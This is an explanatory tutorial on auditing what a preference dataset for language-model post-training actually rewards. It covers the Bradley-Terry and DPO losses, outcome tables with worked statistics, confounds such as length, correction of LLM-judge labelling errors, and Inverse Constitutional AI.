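# Auditing what a preference dataset actually rewards

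## What is a preference dataset, and what does it mean for it to reward something?

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two responses and a label showing which is better. The better response is called the chosen one, the other is called the rejected one, and the prompt with its two responses is called a preference pair. Developers of language models use these datasets in post-training, when a model that can already predict text learns how to answer people, including how much to say, what to refuse, and whether to admit that it does not know. Few of these qualities can be written as a formula, so developers use comparisons. Another reason, which Nathan Lambert gives in his online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that people and AI models can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one.

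The people who design a preference dataset want it to reward certain qualities, such as accuracy or politeness, but the finished pairs may not do so. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* notes that designers have goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness, but that it is unclear which attributes the collected data encodes. Auditing a preference dataset means examining the pairs to try to find out what they reward.

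### How developers make the pairs

A dataset's recipe is the procedure that builds its pairs. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) describe this procedure as drawing a prompt, then two responses to it, then a label for the pair. Recipes differ most visibly in the label.

In the classic method, a person reads both responses and picks the one they prefer. Paid annotators do this under written instructions, and ordinary users do it when a chatbot shows them two answers side by side. Annotators often record how strongly they prefer one response. Anthropic's early work, for example, used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. Lambert notes that developers still reduce such a scale to a chosen-or-rejected label before training, so slight and strong preferences get the same label.

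A serious effort to collect human votes can cost hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, so many teams use an LLM judge, a language model that compares or scores responses, usually with a written rubric. If the judge or annotator gives scores, the developer has to turn them into pairs. In the UltraFeedback dataset, the chosen response is the highest-scoring one for the prompt, and the rejected response is a lower-scoring one picked at random.

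For some tasks, a rule can label the responses. In mathematics, a program can compare each final answer with a known solution, then choose a correct response and reject an incorrect one. For instructions such as "start each sentence with the letter g", a developer can prompt a model once with the instruction and once without it, then use a few lines of code to check which response complies.

In another method, the developer takes the chosen response from a strong model and the rejected one from a weaker model, without comparing the two texts. The developer assumes that the stronger model usually writes the better answer.

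All of these recipes produce the same format, so a file of pairs may not show whether a label came from a careful vote or from an assumption about which model is stronger. The label is also relative. Lambert stresses that the chosen response is often better than the alternative without being correct, and that models can learn from pairs in which both responses are wrong.

### From comparisons to a score

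To learn from pairs, a training method needs a link between the quality of two responses and the choice between them. The usual link is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and it gives the probability that a judge prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

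The sign $\succ$ stands for "wins against", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it.

A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns such a reward. Its training minimizes the average of

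$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

over all pairs, where $y^+$ is the chosen response and $y^-$ the rejected one. The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make a language model produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of the course that accompanies the textbook, points out how much this single number has to absorb: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the annotator's culture and the way the interface framed the comparison.

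Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from a known result. The language model that earns the most reward, after subtracting the drift penalty, has the form

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for the reference model, normally the model as it was before preference training. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

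$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference. What remains is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y^+) - h_\theta(x,y^-)\big]\Big)\Big], \quad \text{where } h_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

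The symbol $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the language model in training, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the pairs. The quantity $h_\theta(x,y)$ is positive if training has made response $y$ more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. The expression inside $\sigma$ is the margin, which measures how far training has shifted the model towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. Lambert points out in *Lecture 6* of the same course that, because the loss depends only on the margin, it can fall even while the chosen response becomes less likely, provided that the rejected one loses probability faster. Rewarding a response therefore means only raising its probability relative to that of the other response in the pair.

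### Intention, recipe, pairs and behaviour

Suppose a team wants a model that answers factual questions correctly when it can, says "I don't know" when it can't, and gives wrong answers as rarely as possible. The intended objective is this ranking of outcomes, with correct answers first, abstentions second and wrong answers last.

To build the pairs, the team samples several answers to each question from an existing model, takes a correct one as the chosen response, and draws the rejected response at random from the rest. The existing model is cautious, so the rejected response is an abstention in 80 of the first 100 pairs and a wrong answer in the other 20.

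The realized objective is the ranking that these 100 pairs reward, regardless of what the team intended. The pairs rank correct answers above both abstentions and wrong answers, but they don't compare abstentions with wrong answers, although that comparison was half the purpose of the exercise. Learned behaviour is what the model does after training on the pairs.

An audit, as the term is used here, checks whether the pairs' realized objective matches the intended one, which it takes as given. Reading the recipe is not enough, because the recipe above looks sensible and the problem lies in what the sampled model happened to write. An outcome table, which counts pairs by what the chosen and rejected responses each do, would reveal the problem immediately. The realized objective also doesn't determine how the model will behave. For instance, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text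 Optimization* (2026) confirmed that DPO on pairs that look unrelated to a trait can still strengthen that trait. Lambert calls the whole chain, from specification to data to behaviour, an "unaudited gap" and attributes part of it to the secrecy of commercial developers.

### Why only the pairs matter

The reward-model loss and the DPO loss both take in prompts, chosen responses and rejected responses. Neither has a term for what the designers wanted or how they built the data, so two teams with opposite aims would train the same model if they arrived at the same pairs and used the same settings.

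A simplified case shows what the loss extracts from the pairs. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse a reward that is linear in features, $r(x,y) = w \cdot \phi(x,y)$. The vector $\phi(x,y)$ lists measurable properties of the response, such as its length or whether it abstains, and the vector $w$ holds one weight for each property. In the Bradley–Terry formula only a difference of rewards appears, and for pair $i$ that difference is $w \cdot \delta_i$, with

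$$\delta_i = \phi(x_i, y_i^+) - \phi(x_i, y_i^-)$$

The loss over $n$ pairs becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma(w \cdot \delta_i)$$

This is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no result, with the chosen-minus-rejected differences as its inputs. What the two responses have in common has dropped out. A step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes the weights by

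$$\frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma(-w \cdot \delta_i)\,\delta_i$$

If all weights start at zero, the factor $\sigma(-w \cdot \delta_i)$ equals 1/2 for every pair, so the first step is $\eta/2$ times the mean difference. This step increases the weight on each feature that chosen responses have more of, on average, than rejected ones.

In the question-answering team's dataset, let the features be three indicators, for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer. The difference is $(1, -1, 0)$ in 80 pairs and $(1, 0, -1)$ in 20, so the mean is $(1, -0.8, -0.2)$. After one step, correct answers have the highest weight, as intended. But abstentions have a weight of $-0.4\eta$ and wrong answers $-0.1\eta$, so the reward ranks wrong answers above abstentions. This ranking comes only from the number of pairs of each kind, since no pair compares a wrong answer with an abstention. With small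 steps, it persists however long training continues.

DPO begins in the same way. In the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive, each pair pushes the model towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one, with a larger weight when the model ranks the two the wrong way round. At the start the model is identical to the reference model, so every margin is zero and every pair has weight 1/2. A pair with an obvious difference in quality therefore starts with the same weight as one that an annotator found almost impossible to call. The weight on a pair then shrinks as its margin grows. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) works through the case in which the model's log-probabilities differ from the reference by a linear function of features, apart from a normalizing term, and there too the update follows the feature difference.

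A property that never differs within a pair gets no direct signal. Its entry in every $\delta_i$ is zero, so no step changes its weight. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses whose features are $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. The difference is $(0,1)$, so no number of such comparisons provides information about the first feature. Movva and colleagues make the same point about values. If the two responses to each prompt are either both secular or both traditional, the dataset cannot measure annotators' preferences between secular and traditional answers, even if those preferences are strong.

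The opposite holds for a property that differs consistently. Suppose every correct answer in the team's pairs cites a source and no rejected response does. The entry for citations is then $+1$ in every pair, just like the entry for correctness, and gradient descent from zero gives the two properties equal weight at every step because nothing in the pairs distinguishes them. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes a more general version, in which each pair's margin is the sum of a factual part that varies from pair to pair and a style part that all pairs share. Under ordinary DPO, the style part enters the summed first gradient once for every pair, always in the same direction.

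A preference dataset can reward a property whether or not that property influenced whoever chose the labels. Movva and colleagues note that a model can learn a feature that doesn't cause human preference. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Anatomy of Post-Training* without relying on hand-picked linear features. If the concepts a reward covers are statistically independent, the reward is a sum of terms, one per concept, and some terms may belong to properties that merely correlate with the labels.

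The linear case is a simplification because a real network's internal features change during training and seldom match the properties an auditor would list. Training can also indirectly shift a property that never differs within a pair, if the network represents it together with one that does differ.

### Where recipe and result part

Wrong labels are the simplest way for a sound recipe to go wrong. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses turns $\delta_i$ into $-\delta_i$. If this happens at random in 10% of pairs, the expected mean difference shrinks to 80% of its size and keeps its direction, so training is less efficient but still has the right target. Errors concentrated in one kind of response are more serious. For example, a judge that regularly mistakes confident wrong answers for correct ones can reverse the direction for those answers.

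A preference dataset can contain confounds even when every label is right. A confound is a property that goes along with the chosen label although nobody meant to reward it, like the citations above. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) explain in *From Weights to Words* that the alternatives in a choice typically differ in many ways at once, so it is generally unclear which differences mattered. Pairing responses from a strong model and a weak one makes this problem more likely, since the responses differ in vocabulary, layout and length as well as in quality.

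Missing combinations of outcomes are harder to notice, because every pair in the file can be correct and free of confounds. None of the team's 100 pairs compares an abstention with a wrong answer, so how training ranks the two depends on how many pairs of each other kind the dataset happens to contain. A dataset can also omit whole types of response. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) shows that if the best responses to a prompt are missing from the comparisons, the DPO loss contains no explicit signal to make them more likely.

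## How do you measure what a set of pairs rewards?

Wrong labels, confounds and missing combinations of outcomes all leave traces in the finished pairs, so an auditor can look for them by labelling the responses and counting. A spreadsheet is enough for the counting. Deciding what to count and labelling the responses correctly take most of the work and carry most of the risk of error.

### The audit step by step

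Before opening the data, the auditor writes down the intended ranking of outcomes, such as "correct, then abstains, then wrong", and defines each outcome. The definitions have to cover ambiguous cases. For example, "I'm not certain, but I think it was 1912" contains both a hedge and an answer, and an auditor who decides how to classify such responses only after seeing whether they were chosen or rejected can unintentionally bias the result. A property that comes in degrees, such as length, needs a threshold. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026), a proposal for correcting DPO for annotators' biases, calls a response long if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as its partner, which excludes pairs of similar length from the count.

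Next, the auditor pools the chosen and rejected responses, shuffles them, and removes anything that reveals whether a response was chosen or rejected, or which model wrote it. The auditor then labels each response on its own, looking only at its prompt and a reference answer. Someone who knows that a response won may start looking for its merits. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a system for finding surface patterns that give away the labels in text datasets, also hides the labels from the language model that proposes the patterns. Where a rule can decide the outcome, as in mathematics and some safety datasets, a program can do the labelling.

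The auditor then puts the pairs back together and fills in the outcome table, with a row for each outcome of the chosen response and a column for each outcome of the rejected one. Pairs on the diagonal have the same outcome on both sides and give no information about the ranking. The others are discordant. For a single property, such as abstaining, the discordant pairs are those in which exactly one response has it. Let $w$ be the number in which the chosen response has the property, $l$ the number in which the rejected one has it, and $n$ the number of all pairs, discordant or not. Four statistics are useful:

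- The win rate is $w/(w+l)$. It is 50% if the pairs don't favour either side.
- The log-odds are $\ln(w/l)$, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{1/w + 1/l}$. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval. Log-odds are on the same scale as rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula.
- The mean difference is $(w-l)/n$. It gives the direction of the first training step in the linear case, and it is small for a property on which few pairs differ, however lopsided those few are.
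- McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the imbalance. Its statistic is $(w-l)^2/(w+l)$, and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

Finally, the auditor repeats the count within each type of prompt, because a total can hide opposite patterns in different parts of the data.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A team wants a model that ranks outcomes as correct, then abstains, then wrong. For each question, the team takes one response from a model with an instruction to be honest and one from the same model without it. The response written under the honesty instruction becomes the chosen one, and nobody compares the texts. The recipe sounds reasonable, but the instruction makes the model abstain even on many questions that it can answer. The outcome table for 1,000 pairs looks like this:

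| Chosen response | Rejected: correct | Rejected: abstains | Rejected: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | – | 20 | 100 |
| Abstains | 400 | – | 300 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 | – |

The other 180 pairs have the same outcome on both sides. From the table, the auditor computes the statistics for each outcome:

| Outcome | Wins | Losses | Win rate (95% interval) | Log-odds (95% interval) | Mean difference | McNemar |
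|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains | 700 | 20 | 97% (96 to 98) | 3.56 (3.11 to 4.00) | +0.68 | 642 |
| Correct | 120 | 400 | 23% (20 to 27) | −1.20 (−1.41 to −1.00) | −0.28 | 151 |
| Wrong | 0 | 400 | 0% (0 to 0.9) | no finite value | −0.40 | 400 |

The realized ranking is abstains, then correct, then wrong, so the pairs reverse the top two places of the intended ranking. Chance can't plausibly explain any of the three results. An auditor who checked only whether wrong answers beat better responses would pass the dataset, because none do. The labels are very consistent, and all 400 violations are in one cell of the table. A single agreement rate would hide this, because 420 of the 820 discordant pairs (51%) follow the intended ranking, which looks like random labelling.

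The 23% win rate for correct answers combines 100 wins in 100 pairs against wrong answers with 20 wins in 420 pairs against abstentions. If the dataset had more pairs of correct and wrong answers, the win rate would rise, although abstentions would beat correct answers just as often. It is better to rank two outcomes using the pairs that compare them directly. Abstentions beat correct answers by 400 to 20, so in a Bradley–Terry model with one score per outcome, the estimated gap between their scores is $\ln(400/20)$, or about 3.0, with a 95% interval from 2.5 to 3.4. A gap of 3.0 corresponds to a predicted probability of 95% that the abstention wins.

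The same model has no finite score for wrong answers. It is fitted by choosing the scores that make the observed results most probable. Wrong answers lost all 400 of their comparisons, so lowering their score always makes the results a little more probable. A lead of 5 gives a 99.3% chance of winning each comparison and a lead of 10 gives 99.995%, but no finite lead gives 100%. Ferrara and colleagues describe the same problem for annotators. If an annotator always picks the response with some attribute when the two responses differ on it, the estimate of that annotator's bias grows without limit.

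Software may hide this by stopping early and printing a large number. A common fix is to add half a win to each side, but the result then depends on the number of pairs. Here it would put abstentions 6.4 ahead of wrong answers and correct answers 5.3 ahead, and most of that difference comes from having 300 pairs of one kind and 100 of the other. Reporting a bound is more honest. With no wins in 400 comparisons, wrong answers probably have an underlying win rate below 0.9%.

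Existing tools compute similar quantities under other names. Feedback Forensics, an app for inspecting preference data, tests objectives such as "prefer the response in list format" by asking an LLM judge to follow them and comparing its picks with the dataset's labels. The app reports each objective's relevance (the share of pairs to which the judge finds it applicable) and accuracy (how often the judge's picks match the labels in those pairs), then computes its strength as $2 \times (\text{accuracy} - 0.5) \times \text{relevance}$. With an error-free judge, "prefer the response that abstains" would have a relevance of 0.72 and an accuracy of 700/720, which gives a strength of 0.68. This equals the mean difference in the table because both formulas reduce to wins minus losses, divided by the number of pairs.

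To find out where the reversal comes from, the auditor splits the pairs by type of question. Suppose that half of the questions are ones the model can usually answer, judging by repeated samples, and half are ones it usually can't:

| Type of question | Abstains over correct | Correct over abstains | Abstains over wrong | Correct over wrong | Same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually answerable | 380 | 10 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
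| Usually not answerable | 20 | 10 | 270 | 60 | 140 |

Nearly all of the unwanted pairs come from answerable questions. On hard questions, abstentions mostly beat wrong answers, as the team intended. Only 30 pairs on hard questions compare an abstention with a correct answer, and their 20 to 10 split gives a McNemar statistic of 3.3, below the threshold of 3.84. The auditor therefore can't tell whether the pairs reward abstentions or correct answers on these questions, and should report that instead of applying the overall result to them.

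### Is it the outcome, or something that goes with it?

Abstentions are usually short, so a dataset that rewards abstaining probably rewards brevity too. The outcome table can't show which of the two a model will learn. The auditor also needs to measure length and format.

The quickest check is to compare the average lengths of the preferred and rejected responses. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) does this for ten public preference datasets. In SHP, a dataset of paired Reddit comments, the preferred comments average 174 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the rejected ones 89. In a dataset derived from OpenOrca, the preferred responses are shorter, averaging 165 tokens against 261. These averages seem fairly stable when different teams compute them. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early dataset of human votes, *RLHF Workflow* reports an average of 82 tokens for preferred responses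 and 74 for rejected ones. *Rufus-Air* (2026), which documents an open post-training recipe, reports 79 and 73 after different filtering. A few very long responses can produce a gap in averages, so it is also useful to report the share of pairs in which the longer response is preferred.

Many other surface features are just as easy to extract. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) computes chosen-minus-rejected differences for 74,508 pairs from the Skywork preference data, for features including character count, lists and words in capitals. Its character count includes the symbols that create bullets and bold text, so formatting adds to a response's measured length, and the two measures overlap regardless of anyone's preferences.

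Logistic regression can separate the effects of properties that only partly overlap. The auditor uses the feature differences within each pair as inputs, as in the linear reward model, and adds a column for the difference in length. The coefficient on abstaining then estimates how much an abstention gains over a response of equal length. Because every response has exactly one outcome, the auditor must fix one outcome's coefficient at zero and measure the others against it. The regression should have no intercept, since the two responses in a pair have no natural order.

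An auditor can separate the effects of two properties only if they don't always vary together. If every abstention is shorter than every correct answer, the 420 pairs that compare them can't show whether brevity or abstaining is rewarded. The 180 pairs in which both responses have the same outcome can help, because their lengths still differ. If the shorter response wins about half of them, brevity alone is an unlikely explanation for the abstentions' 400 wins over correct answers. That conclusion assumes that length matters in the same way in both kinds of pair, which the auditor can't verify. An auditor can also control for too much. When a question needs a long answer, length is part of what makes the answer good, so a regression that holds length fixed will understate how much the pairs reward completeness.

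An auditor can also train a small model, called a shortcut classifier, to use length or formatting alone to predict which response was chosen, then test it on pairs it hasn't seen. Accuracy well above 50% means that a model could get many of the labels right without understanding the responses. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports a similar check on a different type of dataset, in which each family of responses runs from cold to warm in five steps. A classifier using seven surface features, including word count, punctuation and pronouns, picked the right class out of five 43.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among equally common classes. With word count alone, accuracy was 23.6%.

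Length matters more than that last figure suggests. The warmest response was longer than the coldest one in 79.5% of families, by 7.7 words on average. This pattern mostly disappears when the classifier scores responses singly, because lengths vary so much between families. Preference training compares responses to the same prompt, so an auditor should give the classifier the difference between the two responses in each pair. The same paper also describes work by Namjoo and colleagues on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Given a correct and an incorrect answer but not the question, a probe with six features for negation, hedging and length ranked the correct answer higher about 71.5% of the time.

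A high score shows that a shortcut exists, but the people who labelled the pairs may not have used it, and a model may not learn it. For example, Ravuru and Srivastava report that in MNLI, a dataset of labelled sentence pairs, the odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. A model trained on MNLI may still not rely on that word. A low score doesn't rule out shortcuts either, because the classifier uses only the features that someone chose to give it.

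If you test 100 features that have no real link to the preference labels, about five will look significant by chance at a 5% threshold. Ravuru and Srivastava guard against this by splitting the data in two. In one half, they test each pattern against each label with Fisher's exact test, correct for the number of tests, and require a minimum odds ratio and a minimum number of cases. Patterns that pass must pass again in the other half. They also discard patterns that cover nearly all examples of a label, since these are probably part of the label's definition. The same approach suits preference pairs, but McNemar's test is better there because Fisher's test treats the two responses in a pair as unrelated.

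An auditor can't tell from the labels alone whether a property should be rewarded, however careful the statistics. Ferrara and colleagues prove this for their model of annotators. If all annotators become more biased towards an attribute while its true reward falls by the same amount, the probability of every vote stays the same. Votes for long answers, for example, could mean that long answers are better or that all annotators are biased towards them. The auditor has to check the intended objective to decide between these explanations.

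### A second opinion from a reward model

An existing reward model can check far more labels than a person can. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a reward model called FsfairX to score every response in five open DPO datasets. In four of the five, the chosen response scored higher than the rejected one in only 70–80% of pairs.

When a reward model contradicts a label, the label may be wrong, the reward model may be wrong, or the two responses may be nearly equal. Contradictions on 20–30% of the labels therefore don't show that 20–30% of the labels are mistaken. People disagree about as often: *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites agreement rates of 76% for summaries and 73% for answers to general instructions. Djuhera and colleagues point out that UltraFeedback sometimes gives both responses the same score, which makes the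 choice between them arbitrary. The designers may also have wanted something that the reward model doesn't measure. In the invented dataset, a reward model that always prefers an answer to an abstention would contradict all 700 pairs in which an abstention wins. The team would also prefer the answer in the 400 pairs where it was correct, but would prefer the abstention in the 300 where the answer was wrong.

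Agreement between a reward model and a dataset's labels is also weaker evidence if the model learned from similar data. FsfairX comes from Dong and colleagues, whose larger training mixture contains about 849,000 pairs, 340,000 of them from UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback is one of the five datasets that Djuhera and colleagues audited, and it overlaps substantially with another, TuluDPO. Its scores came from GPT-4. If GPT-4 overrates a certain style, FsfairX has probably learned to do the same, and its scores will then agree with the labels that were decided by style. Djuhera and colleagues compared FsfairX with a second reward model, Skywork, on two datasets and found broadly similar score differences. This makes it somewhat less likely that the results reflect a quirk of one model, but it doesn't rule out a fault that both models learned from their training data. Before relying on a reward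 model, an auditor should find out what it was trained on.

Raw scores are also easy to misread. In *Rufus-Air*, a Skywork reward model gives the chosen responses an average of 17.06 in the Arena Human Preference dataset, 9.60 in HelpSteer3 and −4.23 in HH-RLHF. Only differences in reward matter, so a score below zero doesn't mean that HH-RLHF's chosen responses are bad, and *Rufus-Air* warns against ranking the datasets by these scores. The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses is an uncertain guide too. It was widest in HelpSteer3, yet the developers found that the reward model had trouble scoring responses to HelpSteer3's prompts consistently during training.

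### Metrics for comparing datasets

Shen and colleagues proposed three simple ways to compare whole datasets. They tested the methods on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, votes from the LMSYS chatbot arena, and the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, training reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters.

The first metric is how much a reward model gains from more data. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset rose with dataset size, and PKU-SafeRLHF gained the most, at 2.4 to 4.7% per doubling. More data often didn't improve results on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, and sometimes made them worse. In one comparison, 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF did better than 140,000 from HH-RLHF, so a large dataset can't make up for pairs that have little to do with the task.

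To measure how well reward models tolerate label noise, the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the training pairs. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models still reached 79% to 95% of their best accuracy. This fits the linear case, where random flips weaken the signal without changing its direction. The models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, but most of their rankings stayed the same.

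The last metric is how similar the two responses in a pair are. Shen and colleagues computed this from numerical representations of the texts. HH-RLHF has many more near-identical pairs than UltraFeedback. Training on only the less similar pairs often helped the smallest reward model but made little difference to the larger ones.

These metrics can help a team decide whether to buy more data or worry about careless annotators, but they don't identify the rewarded property. A consistent fault can even improve the results. The invented dataset would probably do well on noise tolerance, because abstentions win 97% of their discordant pairs and a reward model would still learn that pattern after many random flips. Held-out accuracy would look good too, since the held-out pairs contain the same reversal.

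### Errors in the labelling

Every statistic so far assumes that the outcome labels are right. Reading pairs by hand is the most direct way to check, and the necessary sample is smaller than people tend to expect. To estimate a share $p$ to within $\pm d$ with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

pairs drawn at random. The requirement is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it comes to about 96 pairs for a margin of 10 percentage points and 385 for a margin of 5. The size of the full dataset barely matters unless it is small.

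Only pairs that differ on a feature count toward its win rate. In the invented dataset, 52% of pairs differ on correctness, so an auditor would have to read about 185 pairs to find 96 that do. Each prompt type that gets its own estimate needs its own sample. The formula also assumes that pairs are independent, but many datasets build several from one prompt. Dong and colleagues' version of UltraFeedback has 340,025 pairs from 63,591 prompts, more than five per prompt. Confidence intervals calculated as if such pairs were independent will be too narrow, so it is safer to sample prompts first and then take one pair from each.

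To label a whole dataset, most auditors will need an LLM judge, and its mistakes don't simply cancel out. Two numbers describe a judge's errors on a yes-or-no question. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of true cases that the judge recognizes, and specificity, $q_0$, is the share of other cases that it correctly rejects. If the true rate is $\theta$, the judge will report on average

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

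and solving for the true rate gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models and illustrate it with a judge whose sensitivity is 0.9 and specificity 0.7. If this judge marks 50% of a dataset's chosen responses as abstentions, the corrected rate is $(0.5 + 0.7 - 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 - 1) = 0.2/0.6$, or 33%. If it marks 30%, the corrected rate is zero, because it wrongly flags 30% of ordinary answers and so would mark 30% even in a dataset with no abstentions.

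The auditor estimates the two error rates from a calibration set, a sample of responses that people have also labelled. Correcting with these estimates adds uncertainty. In the example where the judge reports 30%, Lee and colleagues calculate that an interval narrower than 10 points takes about 200 calibration examples, even with unlimited data for the judge to label. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula, which works only if $q_0 + q_1 - 1$ is not zero. At zero, the judge's answers don't depend on the truth, so no correction can recover the rate.

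*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction. GPT-5.4 judged whether points from two reviewers of the same paper were similar. On 164 human-labelled pairs, it correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs (sensitivity 0.87) and 91 of the 94 others (specificity 0.97). To calculate the interval, the researchers resampled whole papers rather than single pairs 10,000 times, and redrew the two error rates each time. An auditor of preference data can do the same with prompts in place of papers.

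Correction can't make up for a judge that misses most cases. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a system for finding defects in conversations with transaction agents, in which the judge had a sensitivity of about 0.2. The judge reported no defects in one set, but that result is uninformative at such a low sensitivity. Empty cells in an outcome table can be uninformative for the same reason. The claim that wrong answers never win in the invented dataset depends on the judge recognizing wrong answers, and a judge that mistook confident errors for correct answers would leave the same cells empty.

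The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate everywhere. That assumption is doubtful for preference datasets, because the chosen and rejected responses often come from different models or different instructions. In another invented example, 60% of the answers on each side are correct, and the judge's specificity is 90% on both. The judge recognizes 95% of the correct answers on the rejected side, which are plainly worded, but only 75% of those on the chosen side, which are full of hedges. It will then label 61% of the rejected responses and 49% of the chosen ones as correct, a 12-point gap even though the true rates are equal.

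Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a judge can be better at grading one model's answers than another's. The study compares two models on exam questions and measures the judge's quality on each by Youden's $J$ (sensitivity plus specificity minus one). On biology questions, one judge had a $J$ of 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5. A correction that used the same error rates for both models produced a confident estimate of the difference between them, but with the wrong sign. In simulations with a true difference of 5 points, such a correction could be worse than none.

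Fiedler recommends measuring $J$ separately for each source and avoiding a shared correction if the values clearly differ. For a preference dataset, that means calibrating the judge separately on chosen and rejected responses, and by source model where known. Hand-reading pairs from the cell on which the conclusion depends is also worthwhile. In the worked example, that cell holds the 400 pairs in which an abstention was chosen over an answer judged correct. Reading a random 96 of them would show, to within 10 percentage points, what share of the rejected answers were in fact correct.

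## How can an auditor find a rewarded property that nobody thought to check?

An outcome table covers only the properties that the auditor listed. If the chosen responses also flatter the user and flattery isn't on the list, the table won't show it. To find such properties, researchers search the pairs for candidates and then test each one against the labels. The tests resemble the counts and regressions described above, but the auditor doesn't have to supply the candidates. They can come from a language model that reads the pairs or a network that learns how paired responses tend to differ.

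### Asking a language model to guess the rules

Constitutional AI is a training method in which a language model labels responses by following a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run this process backwards. They start from the labels and look for a constitution $c$, with at most $n$ principles, that would reproduce them:

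$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\, p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n$$

Here $p_o$ stands for the original labels and $p_M(c)$ for the labels that language model $M$ gives when it follows $c$. Agreement is the share of pairs on which the two match. Nobody can try every possible constitution, so the algorithm narrows the search in five steps:

1. A language model reads one pair at a time, with its label, and proposes several principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
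2. A clustering algorithm groups principles with similar meanings.
3. The program keeps one random principle from each group.
4. For every remaining principle and every pair, the language model picks the response that the principle favours or marks the principle as irrelevant.
5. The program drops principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs or don't help to reproduce the labels. It ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect picks and keeps the top $n$.

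The first step produces only guesses, so the testing in step 4 is essential. To check the algorithm against known answers, the researchers built datasets of 30 pairs, using three rules for each dataset. One dataset followed arbitrary tastes, such as cats over dogs. Another reversed ordinary standards by rewarding false, useless and impolite answers. With constitutions from the full algorithm, GPT-3.5-Turbo reproduced 87% of the labels in the first dataset and 84% in the second. When the researchers picked principles at random instead of testing and filtering them, agreement fell to 52% and 31%.

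A language model's agreement with the labels is informative about a constitution only if the model wouldn't have picked the same responses without it. On AlpacaEval, a set of pairs with human votes, GPT-4o matched the votes about equally well with and without a constitution. After the researchers flipped every label, a constitution raised GPT-4o's agreement with the flipped labels from 27% to 66%. High agreement on ordinary data therefore doesn't show that a constitution is complete. A model that already favours long answers can reproduce labels that reward length even if no principle mentions length.

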